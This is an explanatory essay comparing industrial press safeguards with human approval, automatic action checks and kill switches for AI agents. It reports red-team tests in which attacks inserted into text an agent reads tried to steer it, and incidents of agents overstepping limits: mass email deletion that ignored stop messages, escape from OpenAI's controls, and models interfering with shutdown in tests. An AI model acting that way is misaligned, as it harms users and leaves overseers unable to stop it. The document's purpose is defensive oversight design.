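**The most serious actions should need approval from two people.** A second pair of buttons on a press protects a second operator, while a second approver for an agent's action provides another chance to notice a mistake. If two people each caught 13.6 percent of dangerous requests, independently of each other, together they would catch 25 percent. If each caught 60 percent, they would catch 84 percent. A second person therefore adds little protection if both are clicking without reading. The real gain will also be smaller than these figures because some mistakes are hard for anyone to notice, and each approver may assume that the other has read the request carefully.

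The evidence for these rules is uneven. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 recorded cases to show that their design could work, but did not compare it with an approval system in use. *Agenra* includes a proof that no protected call runs without an unused, matching permit. Both designs stop an agent from taking actions a person did not approve, but the person can still approve the wrong action. None of the experiments above tested two approvers.

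### Approvals in the bicycle shop

Over three months the owner answered about 1,000 prompts, or about 333 a month. At the 16 seconds that Hossain and colleagues measured for a short prompt, that comes to about an hour and a half a month. The owner has since moved most of the agent's work into a sandbox and replaced its broad tools with narrow ones, so most of those prompts are no longer necessary.

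Suppose the owner also adds two tools. One sends a safety notice when a manufacturer recalls a part, and the other deletes the records of customers who have not ordered in seven years. The owner then decides which actions need approval.

| Action | Who approves | What the approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Edit code and run tests in the sandbox | Nobody | – |
| Refund up to 20 duplicate shipping charges a day | Nobody; the refund program checks each order | – |
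| Refund more than 20 in a day | Owner | The list of orders and the total |
| Release code to the live site | Owner | One version of the code |
| Send a recall notice | Owner | The text and the list of recipients |
| Delete old customer records | Owner and bookkeeper | The list of records |

The limit of 20 counts all of a day's refunds together. Otherwise, an agent that requested them one at a time would never reach it.

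In a typical month, the owner might approve six releases, two lists of refunds and one recall notice. The owner could spend ten minutes on each of these nine prompts in the hour and a half that the old prompts took. Ten minutes is long enough to open a list of refunds and look up a few orders.

When the agent asks to refund the double shipping charges, the refund program writes the prompt from its own records, so the agent's description can't mislead the owner. The prompt shows the original request, "Some people paid for shipping twice, please fix it." It then shows that approving will refund one shipping charge on each of 312 orders, for a total of $1,872, and that the shop can't take the money back. The owner expected a few hundred orders, so the number looks right.

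The program stores the list the owner approved. If the agent later adds another order, the program rejects the new list and prompts the owner again. If the payment system fails after 200 refunds, the approval is used up and the owner gets a new prompt for the remaining 112.

Deleting customer records requires approval from two people. The owner confirms that the program has picked the right customers, and the bookkeeper confirms that the shop no longer needs the records for its accounts. Neither sees the other's answer before giving their own. If the bookkeeper is on holiday, the deletion waits, since the shop can keep seven-year-old records for another two weeks. An owner who works alone could approve the deletion once, then check the list again the next morning and approve it a second time. This is weaker than having a second person check, because the owner may make the same mistake twice,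 but it catches mistakes made when tired or rushed.

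## Light curtains and automatic checks on an agent's actions

If an agent's owner approves only the most serious actions, software has to handle the rest. In press factories, a light curtain similarly stops the ram without anyone having to notice a hand in the way. In the 1970s, an Ohio factory also let the curtain start the press. Automatic action checks now do something similar for AI agents.

### How a light curtain works

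A light curtain is a row of light beams across the opening in front of the dies, with transmitters on one side and receivers on the other. If a hand blocks a beam while the ram is coming down, the controls disengage the clutch and apply the brake. If a hand is already blocking a beam, the stroke can't begin. On an ordinary press, the operator still starts each stroke with a pedal or palm buttons, and the curtain can only prevent or interrupt it.

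A light curtain works by stopping the ram, so OSHA prohibits presence-sensing devices on full-revolution presses, which cannot stop mid-stroke. On presses where OSHA allows these devices, guards must cover every way into the dies that they do not protect. A fault in the device must not keep the press from stopping normally, but it must block the next stroke until someone repairs the device. The employer may switch the curtain off while the ram is rising so that the operator can remove the finished part.

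A light curtain stops the press when any hand crosses its beams, so it protects helpers and passers-by, which a two-hand control does not. It also protects an operator who presses the buttons and then reaches in, as long as the curtain is far enough from the dies for the ram to stop before the hand reaches them.

### Letting the curtain start the press

In presence-sensing device initiation (PSDI), the light curtain's "clear" signal starts the press's stroke. The operator puts a piece of metal between the dies, and the press strokes as soon as both hands are out of the beams. The operator then swaps the finished part for a new piece, and the next stroke starts when the hands come out again. This saves the operator from pressing buttons thousands of times a day.

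European factories had used PSDI for decades, but the American standard of 1971 prohibited it. In 1974 Interlake Stamping of Willoughby, Ohio, asked for an exemption for a 22-ton press with a light curtain and a brake monitor. Sweden's National Board of Industrial Safety supplied a document saying it knew of no accidents related to how the curtain functioned in this mode. OSHA granted a one-year trial permit on 31 August 1976 and repeatedly extended it, according to OSHA's *Revocation of an Experimental Variance and Interim Order* (2014).

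Interlake found that PSDI raised output from its presses by 30 percent over the first five years. When OSHA reviewed PSDI in 2004, the company's president reported 26 years of using it without an injury.

OSHA legalised PSDI on part-revolution presses in 1988, expecting it to raise productivity by an average of 24.3 percent per press. Under the rule, if the press makes no stroke within a set time of at most 30 seconds, PSDI switches off until the operator deliberately resets it. The operator must also reset it after using the stop button. The rule prohibits using PSDI for die setting or maintenance. It also prohibits PSDI on any press where a person could step right through the curtain, because the beams would be clear while the person stood inside.

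Two further conditions proved decisive. OSHA required that no single failure or operating error could cause an injury, and that an outside organisation it had approved validate each system at installation and again every year. It modelled the validation requirement on Sweden and Germany, where the government certified such equipment, and it expected testing laboratories to want the work.

Two organisations briefly showed interest, but none ever applied. Industry sources gave OSHA three reasons:

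- A mechanical press has one brake, one clutch and one transmission, so nobody could certify that a single failure would never injure anyone.
- A validator might be sued after an accident.
- Testing laboratories usually test one type of product against one specification, while this rule covered the press, the sensor, the controls and the installation together.

Interlake therefore remained the only company that could legally use PSDI on mechanical power presses. In 2011 OSHA told it to apply for a permanent exemption. After inspectors visited the two PSDI presses in August 2012, OSHA proposed additional conditions. In September 2013 the company replied that complying would cost too much and that it had disconnected the system. By then it had reported 36 years without an injury. In 2021 OSHA knew of no other plant using PSDI on a mechanical press, yet the rule remains in force. In September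 2025 OSHA published a notice on extending the approval for the rule's paperwork.

### A safe technique or a lack of evidence

Critics of the validation rule had a good case. NIOSH pointed out that OSHA required no outside validation for other safeguards, even though those depend more on the operator. PSDI removes the pedal and buttons, and pressing those by accident was a common cause of the reported injuries. American factories were also free to use PSDI on hydraulic presses. OSHA had assumed that these presses stop safely when they fail, but industry experts replied that a burst hydraulic line can let the ram keep falling.

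Illinois's commerce department argued that stopping a press is more critical than starting it, and that OSHA already let curtains stop presses without outside validation. But on an ordinary press, a curtain that fails to detect a hand causes an injury only if somebody also trips the press at that moment. With PSDI, the false "clear" signal itself starts the stroke, so that failure alone can cause an injury. This difference, which the argument overlooks, justifies a stricter standard for the sensor and its controls, but not a standard that no press can meet, since the single brake can fail however the stroke begins.

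The safety record, however, is too small to show that PSDI was safer than other methods. If Interlake always had two PSDI presses, as it did in 2012, with one operator on each, 36 years of use comes to 72 operator-years. American employers reported about 3.2 injuries a year per 1,000 press operators in the late 1990s. At that rate, two ordinary presses would have had an expected 0.23 reported injuries over the same period, and the chance of having none would have been about 79 percent. Even if the true injury rate was five times as high, that chance would have been about one in three.

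Showing with 95 percent confidence that the injury rate with PSDI was below the reported rate would take about 940 operator-years without an injury, or 36 years on 26 presses. Interlake had also volunteered for the trial, knew that OSHA was watching and reported its own results.

The Swedish experience involved more presses, but the board's statement covered only accidents related to how the curtain functioned. It could leave out an injury caused by a worn brake, for example. Sweden also certified the equipment, so its record can't show how safe PSDI would be without certification.

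The evidence justified a larger trial. NIOSH suggested collecting five years of injury reports from PSDI presses and from presses that combined a curtain with a pedal or buttons, which would have allowed a comparison. In 2004, OSHA decided to revise its whole press standard to closely match the newer industry standard, which allows PSDI without outside validation, but it never did. According to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026), the revision planned in July 2026 would only remove the duty to report press injuries. That would leave the PSDI rule unchanged and end the reports that NIOSH wanted to use.

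### How an automatic action check works

Auto mode, the automatic action check in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, became the default on several plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic describes how a tool call passes through it:

1. Calls that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. So do calls covered by the user's narrow allow rules. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes.
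2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review and undo them through the version history.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a second model. It first generates a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the model examines the same evidence again with step-by-step reasoning and may reverse the decision.
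5. An allowed call runs immediately. If the model blocks it, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which may be persuasive but false, or the results of earlier calls, which may include web pages or files with text written to steer whoever reads it. The drawback is that if the user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the checker can't tell whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up. A separate scan examines tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to steer the agent.

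The checker has more than twenty default rules for what to block, covering destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, using credentials the agent happened to find, and skipping review of changes to shared systems. It then considers exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work in the code) doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

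Some actions stay blocked in auto mode even if the user consents. According to Anthropic, a user who wants to send secrets to an outside address must leave auto mode or run the command personally. These "hard denies" still depend on the model recognising that a call belongs to the prohibited category. A fixed setting that rejects a particular command doesn't depend on the model's judgement. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use such settings to ban the most dangerous commands.

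After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. If there is no one to ask, it ends the run.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews only its requests to act outside it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer also receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, and can look up missing facts. It therefore has more context than Anthropic's checker, but also reads more text that could mislead it. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can then approve one refused action for a single retry, which the reviewer may still refuse.

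*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to an automatic reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Asking a person about every request outside the sandbox would have meant 720 interruptions instead of three.

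A checker can also crash or take too long to respond. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), errors, timeouts and unreadable verdicts all block the action, much as a faulty light curtain must block the machine's next stroke. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes checks that return corrective feedback to the agent. If the agent uses up its retries, the software permanently blocks the call and sends a person the full history.

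### When the verdict starts the action

If an agent has both permission prompts and an automatic check, a person starts each action and the check can only prevent it. This is how a light curtain works on an ordinary press. In auto mode, an "allow" verdict triggers the call, as the "clear" signal starts the press in PSDI. The commercial appeal is also similar. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25 percent more code changes, although early adopters may already have been more productive.

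The two systems differ once the action is under way. A light curtain keeps monitoring the opening during the stroke, so the press can still stop if a hand comes back. An action check approves or blocks a call before it runs and has no further effect on it. If the call starts a 20-minute mailing, the shop's owner may be able to stop it by other means. If it deletes the orders in half a second, nobody has time to correct a mistaken approval. For actions that fast, the check resembles PSDI on a full-revolution press, which OSHA prohibits.

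The owner can therefore let the automatic check approve actions on its own when the shop can interrupt or undo them, and keep human approval for the rest. Some users of auto mode already work this way. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who verifies each call by hand when working on production systems, and a manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health who set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

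No regulator required outside validation before these checks became common. The developers tested the checks themselves and also hired other companies to test them. The tests measure how often a check is wrong, which is easier than certifying, as OSHA required, that no single failure could cause harm.

### The developers' error rates

The table gives the share of dangerous actions that each check missed in tests its developer published. The tests used different actions, so the rows aren't a ranking.

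| Check | Test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earlier version | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Anthropic, earlier version | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, before changes | Apollo Research's attacks | 12% |
| Anthropic, after changes | Apollo Research's attacks | 7% |
| OpenAI | Artificial actions beyond the user's request | 9.7% |
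| OpenAI | Artificial attacks through text the agent reads | 0.7% |
| OpenAI | Hard cases from MonitoringBench, a set of agent runs | 3.9% |

The 17 percent figure comes from real mistakes by agents at Anthropic, which makes it more relevant to everyday work than results from the artificial attacks. But it represents only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The 0.7 percent figure covers three kinds of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8 percent, mostly because the reviewer rated the missed cases too minor to refuse.

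False alarms also matter. Anthropic's earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary calls by its employees. The quick yes-or-no stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of them, but it missed only 6.6 percent of the 52 real mistakes. Adding the reasoning stage removed most of the false alarms but also let more dangerous actions through.

Suppose 2,000 of the bicycle shop's calls reach the checker in a month and ten of them are dangerous. At these rates, the quick stage alone would wrongly block about 170 calls and let fewer than one dangerous call through. Both stages together would wrongly block about eight calls and let nearly two dangerous ones through. A shop that could easily recover from its agent's mistakes would probably choose both stages, while a shop whose agent handled bank transfers might use the quick stage alone and accept the 170 interruptions.

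### Tests by outside companies

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those that the old one had caught.

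The fall from 12 to 7 percent covers both these unseen attacks and the ones Apollo had shared, so the result on the unseen attacks alone is better evidence that the check improved generally. Anthropic warns that 7 percent is not an estimate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the check's weaknesses.

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test whether outsiders could steer an agent through text it reads while working. Anthropic did not see the 72 scenarios in advance. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times against each model, for a total of 720 attempts per model. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the loss of private data.

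| Model | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

The zero is weak evidence of how well Anthropic's check works, because almost no attacks succeeded without it. If the 0.09 percent average without the check covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The effect of a check is easier to see in OpenAI's figures, where auto-review cut successful attacks by about 70 percent.

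Anthropic notes that the test left out safeguards built into each company's own browser tools, and that OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer. The ten runs of each scenario are not independent tests, so even with no success in 72 scenarios, as many as about 4 percent of new scenarios of the same kind could still succeed. Willison, a software developer who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents in 2026, wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

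### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

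This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the study with 1,053 testers, but users chose their own mode. If many of them switch to manual approval for production work, as the engineer at Gusto does, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if people reviewed every call as well as the check did. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged a larger share of one group, the difference in rates across all sessions could be larger or smaller than in these figures. The result is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it doesn't show how much of the difference the check caused.

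### What other researchers found

Independent studies show that a checker's performance depends on the kind of action it judges. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for detecting harmful content. The model missed 15 percent of one set of rule violations by agents and 46 percent of a second set, in which outside text tried to steer the agent. In both tests it wrongly blocked about one harmless action in ten. Its ability to recognise harmful text carried over only partly to tool calls.

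*OSGuard* (2026) found a similar drop for DeAction, a checker that came with a different benchmark. DeAction sorted only 58 percent of OSGuard's actions correctly. The study scores checkers from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The best-balanced checker scored 0.85 on actions it should allow and 0.76 on unsafe ones. On runs with risks added by the researchers, no checker scored above 0.48 overall. So an owner can't assume that a checker with good results on software development will do as well on refunds.

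Some methods also can't avoid false alarms without letting many dangerous actions through. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examines checks that measure how strongly outside text influenced a tool call. That measure can be misleading, because a customer's email ought to influence a refund that the owner has asked for. When set to avoid every false alarm in the test, the checks missed 75 percent of unauthorised actions with one model and 62.5 percent with another.

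### Detecting a hand and judging a request

A light curtain detects whether something is blocking a beam, regardless of whose hand it is or why it is there. An engineer can test the curtain by putting an object in the opening. For PSDI curtains, OSHA caps the size of the smallest detectable object at an inch and a quarter. A curtain can still fail, as the miswired one did, but an electrician can find the fault.

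An action check has to judge what a request means. Refunding 312 shipping charges is correct if the owner asked for it and those customers paid twice, but the same call is harmful if either is false. The checker can get this wrong while its software is working properly, so a self-test like a light curtain's wouldn't reveal the problem.

*StepGuard* (2026) analyses 575 errors by a checker trained to judge individual steps, many of them errors of interpretation. Of the 268 dangerous cases the checker missed, about 20 percent involved malicious intent that it failed to recognise. Misunderstanding a tool, misjudging authorisation or privacy, and overlooking a risk that built up over several steps each accounted for another 17.5 percent. Of the 307 false alarms, 44 percent were harmless uses of sensitive tools.

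Anthropic's checker had similar trouble deciding how far a user's consent extended. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently stress-tested auto mode on this difficulty, using 128 prompts that left the user's authorisation deliberately ambiguous and led to 253 actions that changed something. The shop's owner could run a small version of this test by giving the agent twenty vague requests on the test site and noting which actions the check allows.

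People can also deliberately mislead a checker. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which their reviewer approved commands it should have refused, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never examines its actions.

Judging meaning also makes the check useful. A light curtain can't detect that the metal is crooked, but an action check can detect that an agent is doing something nobody requested. In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the check blocked it. A simple rule might have missed this, because publishing code there is often legitimate.

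When a harmful action has a definite, checkable feature, the shop should use ordinary software to look for that feature. The refund program already does this when it confirms that an order has two shipping charges. The model-based check is better suited to requests that no simple rule can sort, such as downloading an unfamiliar library or contacting a new outside service. If the checker fails, the shop should block these requests. After three refusals in a row, the agent should stop and leave the owner a message.

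## Emergency stops and kill switches

When automatic checks let a dangerous call through, or a person approves one by mistake, somebody has to halt the agent while it is working. Writers on AI agents often take the red emergency-stop button used in factories as a model. On a full-revolution press, the ram finishes its stroke even if someone presses the button, although TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a button that stops a production machine immediately. Engineers treat the button as a backup, and their standards specify in detail what it has to do.

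### The rules for the red button

ISO 13850, the standard on emergency stops, requires that a single human action, such as one push, be able to trigger the stop. The stop must work at all times and in every operating mode. It overrides all the machine's other functions, but it must not interfere with other protective functions, such as putting out a fire or releasing a trapped person.

After an emergency stop, no start command works until somebody deliberately resets the button. The reset itself must not start the machine, because the person resetting it may not be able to see whether anyone is still inside. OSHA has a similar rule for part-revolution presses. A brief push on the red stop control must release the clutch and apply the brake, and the ram can move again only when the operator trips the press in the usual way.

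A button also has to be within reach. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, says emergency stops should be available wherever somebody might need one. Each button has a "span of control", which according to ISO may be a section of the machinery, a whole machine or a group of machines. A helper at the far end of a long sheet can therefore have a button that stops the press, even if they have no control to start it.

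People should be able to press an emergency stop button without first working out what it will do, so the designer has to make stopping safe at any moment. If a stop could drop a load on somebody, a bystander would lose time thinking before pressing the button.

ISO forbids using an emergency stop as a substitute for guards and other safeguards. An earlier edition of the standard, ISO (1996), called the stop a "backup measure". The sensor maker Leuze ranks it below technical safeguards because a person has to trigger it. An operator whose hand is between the closing dies of a press usually has no time to reach for a button.

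The emergency stop button is more useful for preventing the next stroke of a continuously running press. None of the causes in OSHA's injury table concerns the button, so the American reports can't be used to estimate how many injuries it prevents. ISO warns that the button doesn't count as protection against an unexpected start, so repair crews also need lockout.

### Cutting the power or stopping first

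The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 divides stops into three categories. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, describes category 0 as removing power from the machine's motors at once, so that the machine comes to rest without further control. In category 1, the power stays on until the controls have stopped the machine, then goes off. In category 2, it stays on even after the machine has stopped. wenglor's *Stop Category* explains that categories 0 and 1 are suitable in an emergency but category 2 is not. With the power still on, a fault in the controls could set the machine moving again.

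A part-revolution press is well suited to a category 0 stop, because cutting the power applies its brake. OSHA also requires the brake to be strong enough to hold the ram at any point in its travel.

On other machines, cutting the power can create a new hazard. Leuze gives the example of a vertical axis without a brake, which can drop under its own weight once the compressed air is shut off. If a magnetic chuck lost power while holding a spinning workpiece, the piece could fly off. ISO therefore notes that chucks and braking devices may have to keep running during an emergency stop. A robot arm may need its motors to slow it down, and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes a category 1 stop in which the robot halts in an orderly way before it loses power.

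### What a kill switch has to reach

An AI agent's work is spread over several programs, some of which may run on other companies' computers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many machines, so there is no single plug to pull. The bicycle shop has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the owner ends the program that calls the model, the agent makes no new decisions, but work it has already started may continue.

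| What may be running | Why it may continue | What the switch has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model loop | The program sends each result back to the model and carries out the next call | End the program |
| Shell commands | A command can outlive the program that started it | Shut down the whole sandbox |
| Child agents, which the first agent starts to do part of its task | Each has its own loop, perhaps on another machine | End every run that belongs to the task |
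| Scheduled jobs | The scheduler starts them later, whether or not the agent is running | Suspend every job the agent created |
| Calls that other systems have accepted | The mail or payment system already has the request | Pause the queue in that system |

Scheduled tasks are easy to overlook when stopping an agent. In February 2026 Willison quoted Anthropic's instructions for Cowork, a general-purpose agent that runs on the user's computer. If the app was closed when a task was due, Cowork skipped the task and ran it automatically once the user reopened the app. A user who closed the app to stop a bad task would only have postponed it.

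Calls that a tool has already accepted can do the most harm. In the earlier example of a mailing to 6,000 customers, suppose the agent hands the whole list to the mail program in a single call. If the owner kills only the agent after 30 seconds, the mail program keeps running without it and every customer still gets the notice. A switch that also pauses the mail program at that point would limit the mailing to about 150 customers.

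The switch should also revoke the agent's credentials, which blocks new calls from child agents and scheduled jobs that the owner has forgotten. It has to close open connections too, because a database may keep them alive after the password changes. Revoking a credential does not cancel a request that another system has already accepted.

### Stop messages that had no effect

In February 2026, Summer Yue sent chat messages from her phone telling OpenClaw to stop deleting her emails. Meanwhile, the agent ran a command containing a comment about looping until everything old is gone, which appears in a screenshot that Willison describes. Yue later told the agent, in a message quoted in International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, that she couldn't stop it until she had killed all the processes on the computer.

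News reports such as PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing* rely on Yue's own posts, which don't explain why the messages failed. The software may have held them until the agent finished its current steps, or the model may have received them and generated more deletions anyway. In either case, she could message the agent from her phone but had to go to the Mac mini to end its processes.

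The same arrangement had worked well in her earlier trials on a small practice inbox and failed only on the much larger real one. A stop that works on a short task may similarly fail on a long one, when commands have piled up and child agents are running.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* mentions evidence that some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so a kill switch must not depend on the agent's cooperation. It should be a separate program that ends processes and closes connections without sending the model a request. It should run under an account the agent can't use, and the agent should not have permission to change the program.

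For the bicycle shop, this could be a web page that opens on any employee's phone and has one large button. In a factory, anyone nearby can press the red button, but a public web page would let strangers halt the shop's work, so employees have to be logged in. The bookkeeper and the part-time mechanic can both press the button without asking, since a mistaken stop would interrupt work for only a few minutes. Only the owner can reset it, because restarting by mistake could resume the harm.

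### What agent products document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025 and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Another four, Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, can work autonomously but had no documented stop. Some business platforms could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from use altogether. Two of the five browser agents gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had begun.

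The researchers did not test the products, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments, so a product may have a stop that its documentation leaves out. A documented stop button may also end the model loop but leave a scheduled job in place. The survey is about a year old, and some of these products have probably changed since.

People will hesitate to use a kill switch if it can only stop every agent in the company. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells one that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a customer's entire account. It argues that operators hold back when a warning is ambiguous, and that a mistaken stop does little harm if it is narrow. Offering several scopes is sensible for a company with dozens of agents, but choosing the right one takes thought, and ISO wants the person at the button to be free of such decisions. The shop has one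 agent, so its emergency button should stop everything that agent has started. The owner can use narrower controls when there is time to think.

According to Axios, MuleSoft also promises that its stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. A customer should test that promise before relying on it.

OpenAI changed its procedures after agents escaped its controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Software now monitors the agents' reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Pausing by default is a good rule because staff who are unsure don't have to prove that the danger is real. Thirty minutes would be too long for the bicycle shop, whose mail program can reach every customer in 20 minutes.

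Any stop also depends on someone or something noticing the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time, 12 only sometimes, and 20 never. Even an instant kill switch would not have stopped those 20 unless someone noticed them another way.

### Halting half-finished work

Stopping abruptly can leave the shop's data in a worse state than stopping slightly later. Suppose the shop stores each customer's address in a single field, and the agent writes a migration, a program that restructures the live database, to split the address into street, town and postcode. The owner approves the release, and the shop's release program starts converting 40,000 orders in batches of 1,000. During the 18th batch, the owner notices that postcodes are ending up in the town field.

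Cutting off the migration at that instant interrupts the 18th batch. Many databases can treat a batch as a transaction, applying either all of its changes or none. If the shop uses transactions, the database discards the unfinished batch, leaving 17,000 orders in the new form and 23,000 in the old. Without transactions, some orders in the 18th batch may have a street but no town, and somebody has to find them. In both cases, the live site may be unable to read orders in one of the two forms.

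A controlled halt works like a category 1 stop. The release program finishes the current batch, records where it stopped and switches the site to a page that takes no orders. It then closes its database connection, and the kill switch withdraws its credential. This might take ten seconds and convert up to 1,000 more orders wrongly, but the owner knows exactly which 18,000 orders to repair. If the migration copies each address and keeps the original field until somebody has checked the result, the owner can repair the orders by deleting the new fields.

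Refunds need a controlled halt for a different reason. If the switch kills the refund program between sending a payment request and recording the refund, the shop doesn't know whether the customer got the money. Running the refund again could pay the customer twice. It is safer to let the program finish its current refund and accept no new ones. In the shipping case, this costs at most one more wrong refund of $6.

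A mailing that discloses other customers' addresses should stop at once, because every further message does harm and a half-sent mailing is no harder to clean up than a complete one. The sandbox can also be shut down immediately, since it contains only test data and a copy of the code.

The owner shouldn't have to remember any of this in an emergency. The owner should choose a stop sequence for each tool in advance, and one button should start them all. Ordinary software must run these sequences, because relying on the agent to clean up would again make the stop depend on it. Each sequence also needs a time limit. If the release program hasn't finished within 20 seconds, the switch cuts the program's connection anyway, on the assumption that the controlled stop has failed.

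Pausing the agent but leaving its credentials valid resembles a category 2 stop. This is convenient when the owner wants to read a plan before the agent continues but a poor choice in an emergency, because a child agent or scheduled job could still use the credentials.

### Legal requirements and official guidance

The current text of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires that the people overseeing a "high-risk" system be able to intervene or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The provider has to make this possible "as appropriate and proportionate". The article sets no time limit and doesn't list what has to stop, so it is much less specific than the machine standards. But "safe state" suggests that killing a migration halfway would not always be enough.

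The requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, systems that are high-risk because of their use, as listed in the Act's Annex III, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products covered by Annex I must comply from 2 August 2028. AI in machinery will instead come under the EU's Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission must add equivalent requirements there by 2 August 2028. The bicycle shop's agent is probably not high-risk, since maintaining an online shop isn't one of the listed uses.

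The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop running a model, cut off users and shut the system down. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The government could order a shutdown after a serious incident, and a company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* links the proposal to OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack that same week.

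The bill is aimed at developers, but such a shutdown would also affect the shop. If the developer switched off the model, the agent would halt mid-task while the mail program kept sending. The bill also asks the government to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version. Whether or not the bill passes, the model can become unavailable without warning, for instance after a network fault. The shop's tools should therefore survive an abrupt stop, even though the kill switch normally uses a controlled one.

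Official guidance for organisations that use agents is closer to the shop's needs. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Introduction* to its Australian government guidance recommends kill switches and rollback, so that staff can quickly halt an agent and restore the last known safe state. A Singaporean framework, summarised in Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, includes ways of taking malfunctioning agents offline. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which several security agencies wrote together, recommends that organisations be able to interrupt an agent during a task and that they test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from an incident.

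### A timed stop drill

To find out whether the kill switch works, the owner has to use it on an agent that is busy. The drill takes place on the test site, where no message reaches a customer and no money moves:

1. The bookkeeper starts a long task that involves a child agent, a slow shell command, a migration, a series of refunds and a mailing to 6,000 invented customers. The agent also schedules a job to run ten minutes later.
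2. At a time the owner doesn't know in advance, the bookkeeper triggers an alert and notes the time.
3. The owner presses the stop button, using whatever device is at hand.
4. The bookkeeper reads the logs of the database, the mail program and the refund program to find the last action in each. The agent's own screen doesn't count as evidence, because accepted calls don't appear there.
5. They wait until the scheduled job is overdue, then reset the button and watch for another ten minutes.

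The limits depend on how much harm the shop can tolerate. Suppose the owner decides it can tolerate 900 copies of a mistaken recall notice. At five messages a second, the whole response can take up to three minutes.

| What to measure | Pass |
|---|---|
| From the alert to the last message | 3 minutes or less |
| From pressing the button to the last message | 5 seconds or less, so at most 25 messages |
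| New tool calls from the agent or its child agent | None later than 5 seconds after the button |
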